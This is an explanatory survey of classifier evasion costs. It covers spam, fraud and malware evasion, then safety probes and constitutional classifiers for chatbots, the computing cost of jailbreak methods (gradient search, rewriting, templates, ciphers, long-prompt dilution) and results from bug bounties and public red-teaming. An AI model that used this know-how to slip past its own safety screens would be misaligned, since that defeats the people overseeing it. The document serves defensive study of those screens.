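If the attacker changed nothing in the set, feature i adds no cost. The new formula can also represent two changes that cancel each other out. Suppose the ideal message contains "money" but not "cash", the two words are substitutes, and each has a penalty of 1. Replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2 under Lowd and Meek's formula, because two features change, but a cost of 0 under the new formula, because the message still contains exactly one of the two words. Deleting "money" without replacing it still has a cost of 1.

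Li and Vorobeychik simulated both kinds of attacker on email from the American energy company Enron, using small spelling changes to produce the substitutes. Evasion cost much less under the new formula, and the difference grew with the number of substitutes allowed. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore succeed more often than the old formula predicts, and a defender who used that formula to set a margin would make it too small. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) compared substitutes that differed by up to two, three and four letters, and found that the classifiers' errors rose as the sets of substitutes grew.

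Filters that use few features are the most vulnerable. Designers often discard features that carry little information, because a classifier with too many can fit chance patterns in its training data. Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 2 and "cash" a weight of 1.5. Replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by only 0.5, but if the designer has dropped "cash" because it is rare, the score falls by the full 2. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 features of the Enron mail. When they added an attacker, the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to rise, even if the attacker could not use substitutes. Substitutes let the attacker cause even more errors.

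The simpler of their two defences treats a word and all its substitutes as a single feature, which counts as present if any of them appears, so replacing "money" with "cash" doesn't change the score. On the Enron mail, this often worked better than two earlier methods that also model the attacker. It did relatively poorly on the linguistics-list mail that Dalvi and colleagues had used, although an ordinary classifier already made few errors there. Merging words discards information, since "cash" may be common in honest mail even if "money" is not, and it protects only against substitutes the defender has thought of.

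The second defence chooses the weights by anticipating each attacker's best disguise. It minimises

α × (loss on harmless messages) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacks after disguise) + λ × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error and the last term discourages the filter from using more features than it needs. This method had the lowest error on both sets of mail and on a third set of data about web advertisements. When the attackers had more queries, it spread its weight over more features, as the theory of l1 costs would suggest. In the 2018 paper it also beat a classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight, which is the dual norm for l1 costs. One likely reason is that the dual norm assumes an attacker can push the best feature as far as necessary, whereas these attackers could only add or remove words.

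In the main comparison, however, the attackers could make only 5 or 10 queries, while the typical search in Lowd and Meek's experiment took at least 9,000. The method is also slow, and Li and colleagues put its limit at 10 to 30 features. Their own retraining method, which is approximate, performed nearly as well on 30 features of the Enron mail and could handle 2,000, so it was the only practical choice for a realistic filter.

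### Attackers who spend more where they gain more

The experiments described so far treat every successful message as equally valuable. But in fraud, getting a $2,000 payment past a filter is worth far more than getting a $20 one through. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, tested what happens when a defence ignores this difference.

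Kireev and colleagues studied tabular data, in which each example is a row of fields such as income, age and type of phone. Measuring a change by its distance from the original makes little sense for this data, because nobody can say how far an Android phone is from an iPhone, or whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is too small to notice. They instead estimated how much an attacker has to pay for each change.

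| Data | What the classifier predicts | Examples of assumed costs | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 3,400 Twitter accounts | whether an account is a bot | $0.025 to raise likes per tweet, $2 to raise the number of tweets | number of followers |
| about 600,000 payments | whether a payment is fraudulent | $0.10 for a different device type, $0.20 for another email domain, $20 for another type of card | amount of the payment |
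| 300,000 loan applications | whether the applicant will repay | $0.10 for a different hour of application, $10 for a phone number, $1,000 for a false level of education | size of the loan |

Some of these prices came from darknet markets, while others were rough guesses for the sake of an example. The most interesting one is for credit scores, which run from 0 to 1 in the loan data. People can raise their score by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account with them. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each such arrangement costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to 1, which gives

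cost = $10,000 × log₂ [(1 − old score) / (1 − new score)]

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Under a norm, the first change would cost five times as much because it is five times as large. This cost function is at least based on a description of what the attacker does, even if both numbers in it are invented.

Kireev and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker. The first has the same budget for every example. The second wants a minimum profit τ and will spend up to

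gain − τ

on each one. If τ is $50, this attacker will spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 payment and up to $1,950 to disguise a $2,000 payment, and won't bother with a $40 payment. Both kinds could test as many inputs as they liked and see the exact score each time, which is more than most real fraudsters can do. The attack repeatedly made the change that improved the score most per dollar. On the payment data, the disguises it found cost 1.8 times the minimum on average and exactly the minimum in the median case, although a few cost more than 100 times as much as necessary.

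Without a defence, attackers could get nearly every test payment past one neural network, for an average profit of $125. The defences add disguised examples to the training data. One version assumes the same attacker budget for every example, as most earlier defences do. The other assumes that the attacker will spend up to the gain minus τ, so it concentrates on the most valuable examples.

When the defender guessed the attacker's type correctly, both versions worked reasonably well. Attackers with a fixed budget profited only if they spent more than the defender had planned for, but a defender who planned for $10 and faced an attacker with $1,000 lost heavily. The uniform defence did much worse against attackers who spent more where they gained more. On the payment data it made fraud harder, but planning for a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that the defender would have done better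 to ignore every field an attacker could change. On the loan data it helped little, and training against a budget of $4,000 increased the attackers' average profit.

That rise may look worse than it was, because Kireev and colleagues averaged profit over successful attacks only. A defence that stops small attacks but misses large ones can raise this average while lowering total profit. This is still a poor result for the lender, because the large attacks matter most. Someone who stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars from a loan won't stop at $4,000. A margin based on a single value of the gain G is therefore too wide for small loans and too narrow for large ones.

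The defence that accounted for attackers' gains gave better protection against profit-seeking attackers than the uniform one at the same accuracy, and did about as well against attackers with fixed budgets. On the loan data, planning only for attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit still cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend this defence when the defender doesn't know what the attacker is after. When attackers could also change the amount of a payment, and with it their gain, training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection.

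Kireev and colleagues also measured the accuracy of classifiers that ignore every field an attacker can change. Under the assumed rules, an attacker cannot evade these classifiers.

| Data | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy with only the fields attackers can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Loan applications | 68.0% | 55.6% |

This simple approach lost so little accuracy on the Twitter accounts that no more sophisticated defence was worth testing. On the loans, it left a classifier only slightly better than guessing, which scored 50.1%. How much a cost model can help therefore depends on how much of the useful evidence the attacker controls.

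Kireev and colleagues say their main limitation is that they rely on strong assumptions. The defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, costs and budget, and the value of each success. A lower bound on the costs is enough, but the lower the bound, the more accuracy the defender loses.

### Changes that no program can make

The simulated attackers in these experiments could change each feature directly, but malware writers have to change the program itself. A malware filter reduces a program to a list of features, such as the functions it calls, and an attacker can calculate the lowest-cost change to that list that would get the program past the filter. The attacker then needs a program that has the new features and still does its job, and there may not be one. In that case, the formula understates the cost of evasion.

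*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this problem. A function φ turns a program z into features φ(z). The attacker wants features x + δ and needs a program z′ such that φ(z′) = x + δ. For images this is often manageable, because an attacker can trace how each pixel affects the score. For software, φ usually can't be inverted or differentiated, so the attacker has to edit the program and see which features result.

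Edits also tend to change features the attacker didn't want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, if the gap is 1 and adding a certain feature would lower the score by 2, that feature is more than enough by the dual-norm calculation. But if the code that contains it also brings in two features with weights of 0.5 and 0.7, the score falls by only 0.8, and the filter still blocks the program.

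According to Pierazzi and colleagues, anyone who claims to have found a realistic attack should state four things:

- which edits the attacker can make, since it may be possible to add code but not to remove any
- what the program must still do afterwards, and which tests check that it does
- whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspected it
- whether the changes would survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code

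They found that several earlier attacks on malware filters fell short on at least one of these points. One left traces that simple checks could detect without machine learning. Another may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many of the altered apps failed. A success rate based only on changed features would not reveal either problem.

Attackers can evade a malware filter even though the altered program must still work. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that respected all four constraints and tested it with a collection of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version that other researchers had strengthened against evasion. The attack was automatic, produced thousands of altered apps and took a few minutes per app on average. They also argue that a limit on the total change in features, which much earlier research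 imposed, matters less for real programs, because an attacker doesn't care how many features change as long as the program works. Counting features can therefore make an impossible evasion seem easy, or overstate the difficulty of an easy one.

### What carries over to chatbot messages

Cross-substitution is a bigger problem for a chatbot's classifier than for a spam filter, because an attacker can replace whole sentences as well as single words. The defender can't list every equivalent wording, so merging substitutes into one feature isn't practical. The nearest alternative is a classifier that gives similar scores to messages with similar meanings. Classifiers built on language models are more likely to do this than a list of words, but the defender would have to test how well a particular one does it.

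A chatbot provider also can't ignore whatever the attacker controls, since the attacker writes the entire message. Evidence outside the text, such as the age of an account or the verified identity of its owner, is harder to fake. It can help a provider decide how strict to be with someone, but it is little help in judging whether a particular request is harmful.

The results on unequal gains carry over to chatbots. An attacker who wants help with a weapon will put in more effort than one who wants a rude joke. A provider that uses the same margin for both will block too many harmless requests to stop the jokes, and will make help with weapons too easy to get. Separate classifiers for biological or cyber threats allow a different margin for each. But a payment has a known amount and a chatbot request doesn't, so the provider has to guess what an answer is worth to the attacker. The harm an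 answer could do to others is a poor guide to this, because some people may want dangerous information badly while others may only be curious whether they can get it.

Of the constraints on disguising malware, the need to preserve function matters most for chatbots. Almost any text is a valid message, whereas a modified program may not run. But the chatbot still has to understand the disguised request, and its answer has to contain what the attacker wanted. Malware writers can use automatic tests to check that a modified program still works, but checking a disguised request requires someone to send it to the chatbot and judge the answer.

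## Experiments on language models and their screens

In the spam and fraud experiments, each feature was a word or a field on a form, so researchers could assign a cost to changing it. Nobody can do that for a chatbot's classifier, because it works on thousands of numbers with no everyday meaning. Experiments on language models instead measure which attacks get through and what the attacker spends or loses.

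### Probes that reuse the model's computation

Running a separate classifier on every message takes a lot of computing. For example, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the computing required. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared linear probes, which reuse the main model's activations, with separate classifiers of several sizes.

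A language model produces a set of activations for every token, so a probe needs a rule for combining them. Cunningham and colleagues tried three:

- A mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average.
- A moving-average probe scores each token, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports the highest value the average reaches.
- A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biology, and scores only the last token.

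The choice between a plain average and a running average matters most for long prompts. Suppose 10 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 are dangerous and score 0.9 each, while all the others score 0.01. The plain average is 0.011, hardly different from that of a harmless prompt, but the running average reaches 0.79 by the third dangerous token.

They also retrained just the last layer of the main model as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the layers before it.

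The training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions about dangerous biology and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get a harmful answer out of a model. Many of the harmless test prompts looked harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compared how many attacks each screen caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

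| Screen | Added computing, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | worse than a separate classifier that adds 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | about the same as a separate classifier that adds 25% |

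The computing figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

A probe can also serve as the first stage in front of a stronger classifier. The computing per harmless prompt is then

total = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of them to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the main model's computing, instead of 100%. In the tests, such combinations cut computing more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

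A major limitation is that nobody was trying to beat the probes. The human testers had attacked other models and knew nothing about these screens. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model under attack. In a two-stage system, an attacker would only need to fool the probe. The results show that probes perform well for the compute they use against attacks designed for other targets, but not how much more effort a probe demands from an attacker who knows about it.

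### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on data with no long prompts and tested them on inputs that differed from that data. In one test, the harmful request came with several entire code repositories, which brought the typical prompt to about 900,000 tokens. In another, a language model rewrote each attack to look innocent, and an automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful.

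| Screen | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Probe that Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack. Counted in changed words, this attack would look hopelessly expensive, but it takes very little effort.

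The moving-average probe caught the long attacks but blocked 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Its score is the highest value along the prompt, and among a million tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. It also blocked three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The probe that Google selected is no longer linear. It runs the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This fixed most of the problems with long prompts without training on them. Training on long prompts had made one type of probe 22 times as expensive to train.

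Rewriting is harder to defend against. The theory left open whether a low-effort paraphrase would change the activations a probe reads enough to evade it, but in this test it often did. A single automatic rewrite that used no information about the probe raised the mean probe's miss rate from 13.7% to 47.6%. Giving the rewriter feedback and letting it try again did not work significantly better.

These figures also provide some evidence about Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text. Google's selected probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but on a collection of known bypasses it missed 2.4%, compared with 8.7% for Flash. So the argument seems to hold for only some disguises. The comparison is imperfect because Flash followed a fixed prompt and wasn't trained for this task.

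Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Stricter thresholds would have caught more attacks. Security professionals still had more trouble than other users, because the selected probe blocked 6.7% of harmless short cybersecurity questions and Flash blocked 14.1%.

The best probes performed about as well as the language-model classifiers while using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. Google also tried a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to Flash. This made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone with about one fiftieth of the computing, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. A defender could use the saved computing for a stronger second stage, but Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce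 the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

### Counting the computing in an attack

The probe experiments count successful attacks but don't measure the effort each one took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's effort in computing operations. It tests language models that rely on their own safety training, with no separate classifier. Its figures therefore cover only the effort of getting a harmful answer from the model, and someone attacking a screened chatbot would also have to get past the classifier.

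They let an attacker make up to ten attempts at each harmful request and added up the operations of every model involved: the target, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that decides whether the answer is harmful. Running a model takes roughly

operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4.2 trillion operations for 300 tokens.

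They plot the share of successful requests against the average computing spent per request to get a risk-compute curve. Suppose an attacker has ten requests. Three succeed on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third. The attacker has then made 10 + 7 + 6 = 23 attempts and succeeded with half the requests. If each attempt takes 10 trillion operations, reaching 50% success takes 230 trillion operations, an average of 23 trillion for each of the ten requests.

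The study covers three types of attack. Gradient search uses the target model's weights to find text that makes the model comply, and tests more than a hundred candidates per attempt. In automatic rewriting, a second language model revises the request after each refusal. Fixed templates are ready-made wordings that fit any request. The table gives the computing needed per request, in trillions of operations, for a 50% success rate on a standard set of 200 harmful requests.

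| Model | Gradient search | Automatic rewriting | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the computing needed rose 20-fold for gradient search but only 2.8-fold for fixed templates. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from model size, because gradient search consists mostly of running the target model, and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. The largest model was also somewhat harder to attack with gradient search, whose success rate within ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%. The rate for fixed templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

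Extra safety training raised the computing needed for attacks that use automatic rewriting and, slightly, for those that use fixed templates, but it made the model more vulnerable to gradient search. Within ten attempts, gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests to the original Qwen3 model and 67% of requests to the one with extra training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas gradient search finds strings that no person would write.

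Later training can also undo earlier gains in resistance to attack. In Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published each stage of training, the version fine-tuned on example conversations was the hardest to attack. Attacks using fixed templates took 52 trillion operations to reach 50% success against that version, and 26 trillion against the final one.

The amount of computing an attack needs also depends on the type of harm. Against the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, fixed-template attacks needed about five times as much computing for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons, attackers got more success per operation than they did against the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think these differences arise because the training data covers some harms far more thoroughly than others.

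An attacker who can't access a closed model's weights can run the gradient search on a small open model and try the result on the closed one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this kind of transfer, 15% of requests succeeded against a model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate soon levelled off, so more computing would not have helped.

### What the computing costs in money

Even the highest figure in the table, 400 trillion operations, costs only about $0.002 to compute. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second needs four seconds for it, at a rental price of $2 an hour. The 20-fold increase from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model therefore raises the cost from about $0.0001 to $0.002.

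The running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report give a more realistic cost estimate. A run of 200 requests took 3 to 10 processor hours with gradient search and half an hour to an hour with the other attacks. At $2 an hour, gradient search costs 3 to 10 cents per request and the others cost 0.5 to 1 cent. These figures are higher partly because they include the requests that used up all ten attempts, and probably also because processors rarely reach their full speed on this kind of work.

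Some attempts fail, so the cost per success is higher. *TRACE* (2026) calculates it as

cost per success = average spending per request / success rate

At 10 cents per request and the 73% success rate of gradient search on the largest Qwen2.5 model, each success costs about 14 cents on average. This average can mislead an attacker who wants one particular answer. If half of all requests succeed at the first attempt and the rest never do, the average looks affordable, but ten attempts at one of the hard requests would all fail.

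A judge model may also count failed attacks as successes. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people checked 500 answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, including many that automated judges had marked as successful attacks. Only 14% of the answers that one judge had marked as successes were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a different judge, but if only 14% of its successes were real, the cost per success would rise from 14 cents to about a dollar.

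The computing costs in these tests are too low on their own to deter anyone with a reason to attack. The models are small, but a thousand times as much computing would raise the $0.002 cost to only about $2.

Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays for messages, while the provider does most of the computing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore defines the cost of an attack as the expected spending on queries before the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate jailbreak in a pool on a few requests and fully tests only the promising ones. Screening 200 candidates with five queries each, at one cent per query, would cost $10. This definition leaves out the cost of creating the pool, which is probably the larger expense.

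*Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a total of computing operations combines resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't find out how much computing a closed model uses. It compares attacks by the number of calls to the target instead. For a chatbot that seems the better unit, because each message risks a ban. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score that falls with the number of steps it took:

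score = 1 − 0.2 × (steps used / steps allowed)²

An attack that succeeds at the last permitted step still scores 0.8. The score can help rank attacks, but a defender can't use it to set a margin because the weight of 0.2 is unrelated to what an attacker would be willing to spend.

All of these figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt theirs to the models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no successes. The amount of computation measured for fixed attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a capable attacker needs. However, adapting an attack also takes skilled work, which a count of operations does not include.

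### How much worse the answers get

An attacker who bypasses a model's safeguards may get a wrong answer. It is hard to measure how much the bypass worsens answers in real attacks, because judging a weapon recipe takes an expert and nobody knows how good the answer would have been without the bypass. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers were known.

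They did this in three ways. They instructed a model to refuse a topic, trained it to refuse, or reworded the questions so that its existing safety training would reject them. A sum about apples, for example, became a sum about bombs. They then used eight bypasses to get the model to answer anyway, and compared its accuracy with that of the unmodified model:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

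The accuracy after the bypass covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax. The tests used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, 1,000 grade-school maths problems, and competition maths problems.

The most damaging bypass reduced accuracy in maths by 92%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters normally solves 93.9% of the grade-school problems, so a drop that large leaves it solving fewer than one in ten. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the question. But showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers largely preserved its accuracy, as did further training that undid its refusals.

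Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy on the reworded maths problems. Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss against a baseline of the same problems with unicorns and magic potions in place of the bombs, to make sure that the bypass caused it rather than the strange wording.

The size of the tax had no clear connection to how often a bypass worked, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a higher tax to get a bypass that works more often. Harder maths problems did not consistently raise the tax. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on the Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters as on the one with 8 billion.

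### Stronger models lose less

In a later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about larger models. They tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the bypasses came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. To avoid understating what an attacker could get, they tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result for each bypass.

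On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 bypasses used. Weaker models often couldn't decode the message, so they had little chance of answering correctly.

Both studies may be right. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes within one family of models from 2024, and few of their attacks required the model to decode anything. Zhu and colleagues compared models that differ in much more than size. The study's multiple-choice format also limits how far accuracy can fall, because guessing among four options gets 25% right on average. The lowest score on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's earlier tests, 32%, was close to that. The newer study is the better guide to current chatbots, although it covers only one company's models and the company tested them itself.

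Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that depends mostly on memory. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five sets of questions.

Bypasses that added more tokens also tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between tokens added and accuracy lost was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. So a simple measure of distance, despite its faults when applied to text, partly predicts how much accuracy these attackers lose.

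An attacker will look for the bypass that loses the least ability among those that get through, not an average one. Most of the 28 bypasses rarely got past Anthropic's current classifier, and some of the complex ciphers that did reduced the model's ability by about a third. But an automated search aimed at the classifier got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests through and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Within that search, the versions that evaded the classifier most thoroughly did no more damage to the answers than the others.

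In the margin rule, a loss of answer quality reduces G, the value of success. If an answer's value is proportional to its accuracy, a 2% loss of accuracy lowers G by 2%, and the defender can relax the margin by at most 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on lower quality when arguing that a model is safe to release.

Small losses can still add up over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, and the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and the attacker can't detect them, the chance of getting all ten right is 35%. A loss of 7.7% per answer lowers it to 16%, and a loss of 2% lowers it to 28%. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, a selection of the bypasses reduced performance by 40% on average. Experts could recover some of this loss by checking the answers and asking again.

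## Red-teaming of deployed classifiers

Attacks need so little computing that a classifier can deter attackers only by making them work for a long time. AI companies measure this effort by paying outsiders to attack their systems and recording how long they take and what they find. The most detailed figures come from tests of Anthropic's classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

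### The first bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what they should allow and block. In chemistry, for example, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples to add variety, included known bypass methods, and had a model generate further attacks. Harmless questions from contractors helped the classifiers learn what to let through. The company can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data.

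A single high score from the output classifier stops the answer, and the system can't retract text the user has already read. Over the course of training, Anthropic therefore shifted from grading each of the classifier's predictions separately to grading the highest one so far.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single bypass. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of key facts was at least half that of an unprotected model's answers. The reward rose with the number of questions answered. Testers knew the system's design and, for most of the programme, could revise a report once after learning which answers had counted.

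Anthropic estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours trying to get past the classifiers, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves, which may be too high. Testers submitted 113 reports, and the company paid out $95,000. No report obtained answers to all ten questions, though nine reports obtained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report obtained answers to more than five, and no tester obtained answers to more than six across all their reports. Even these figures may overstate the testers' success, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

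They use the best tester's score of six out of ten to show what this would mean for a long project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. Their model, which they present only as an illustration, also allows for partial answers. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but testers succeeded on one question in only four reports and on another in more than 30. A real attacker might also find the missing steps elsewhere.

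The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many for a commercial chatbot, so Anthropic built a second version with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. This version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

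So the version that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack was unusable, and the usable version had faced only automated attacks.

### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a chatbot protected by classifiers meant to block help with chemical weapons. Participants had to get the chatbot to answer eight questions, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their bypasses to be universal and another to be borderline. It had promised $10,000 for the first complete set of answers and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but paid the four a total of $55,000.

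Two conditions made the red-teaming exercise easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep building on partial successes.

The universal jailbreak is compatible with the result of the earlier bounty, in which nobody found one. One participant in 339 succeeded. If each of the 183 active testers in the bounty had had the same chance, the probability that all of them failed would have been 58%. The prototype was also much stricter than any classifier the public would tolerate. A few hundred people failing to find a bypass is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a few hundred thousand tried.

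### From separate judgements to the whole exchange

In later tests, attackers produced harmful exchanges in which neither the message nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so Anthropic switched to the exchange classifier. This classifier first scores the message alone, as an input classifier does, and then keeps scoring the conversation as the model generates its answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if a single bypass gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

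| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Added computing, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
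| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few discoveries. If the last system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, compared with the 19 expected at the first system's rate. Exchange classifiers are therefore probably better than separate ones, but there are too few discoveries to tell which of the three newer systems is the strongest.

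For the last two systems, Anthropic also restructured the rewards, replaced half of the questions, and gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria. This probably helped the testers, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than their rates suggest. The systems guarded different Claude models, but Anthropic doesn't think this mattered much.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 sample. But compared with Anthropic's later version of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. The saving in computing is much clearer, as the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing of the chatbot it protects.

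Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a bypass that answered all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools, although that system had also looked strong in its bounty.

### Why a low-cost first stage allows stricter thresholds

The probe in the final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 queries in every million. The system refuses about 500 of them. If the probe refused everything it flagged, there would be 110 times as many refusals.

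In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a single classifier that blocked 0.05% of harmless messages had a threshold of 3.29 and missed 24% of undisguised attacks. A first stage that is allowed to flag 5.5% of harmless messages can use a threshold of 1.60 and misses only 0.8% of those attacks.

The second stage can be stricter too, because most harmless traffic no longer reaches it. It can wrongly block 0.9% of the harmless messages it receives and still keep refusals at 0.05% overall. If its errors were independent of the first stage's, its threshold could fall from 3.29 to 2.36. The two stages together would then miss about 6% of undisguised attacks instead of 24%, and 32% instead of 61% if attackers could lower both scores by 1.

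In practice, a message that one classifier scores as suspicious tends to be scored that way by the other, so combining them helps less than it would if they were independent. Anthropic found that scores from a probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less than scores from two ordinary classifiers. A probe is therefore a good addition to an ordinary classifier, and it also takes little compute.

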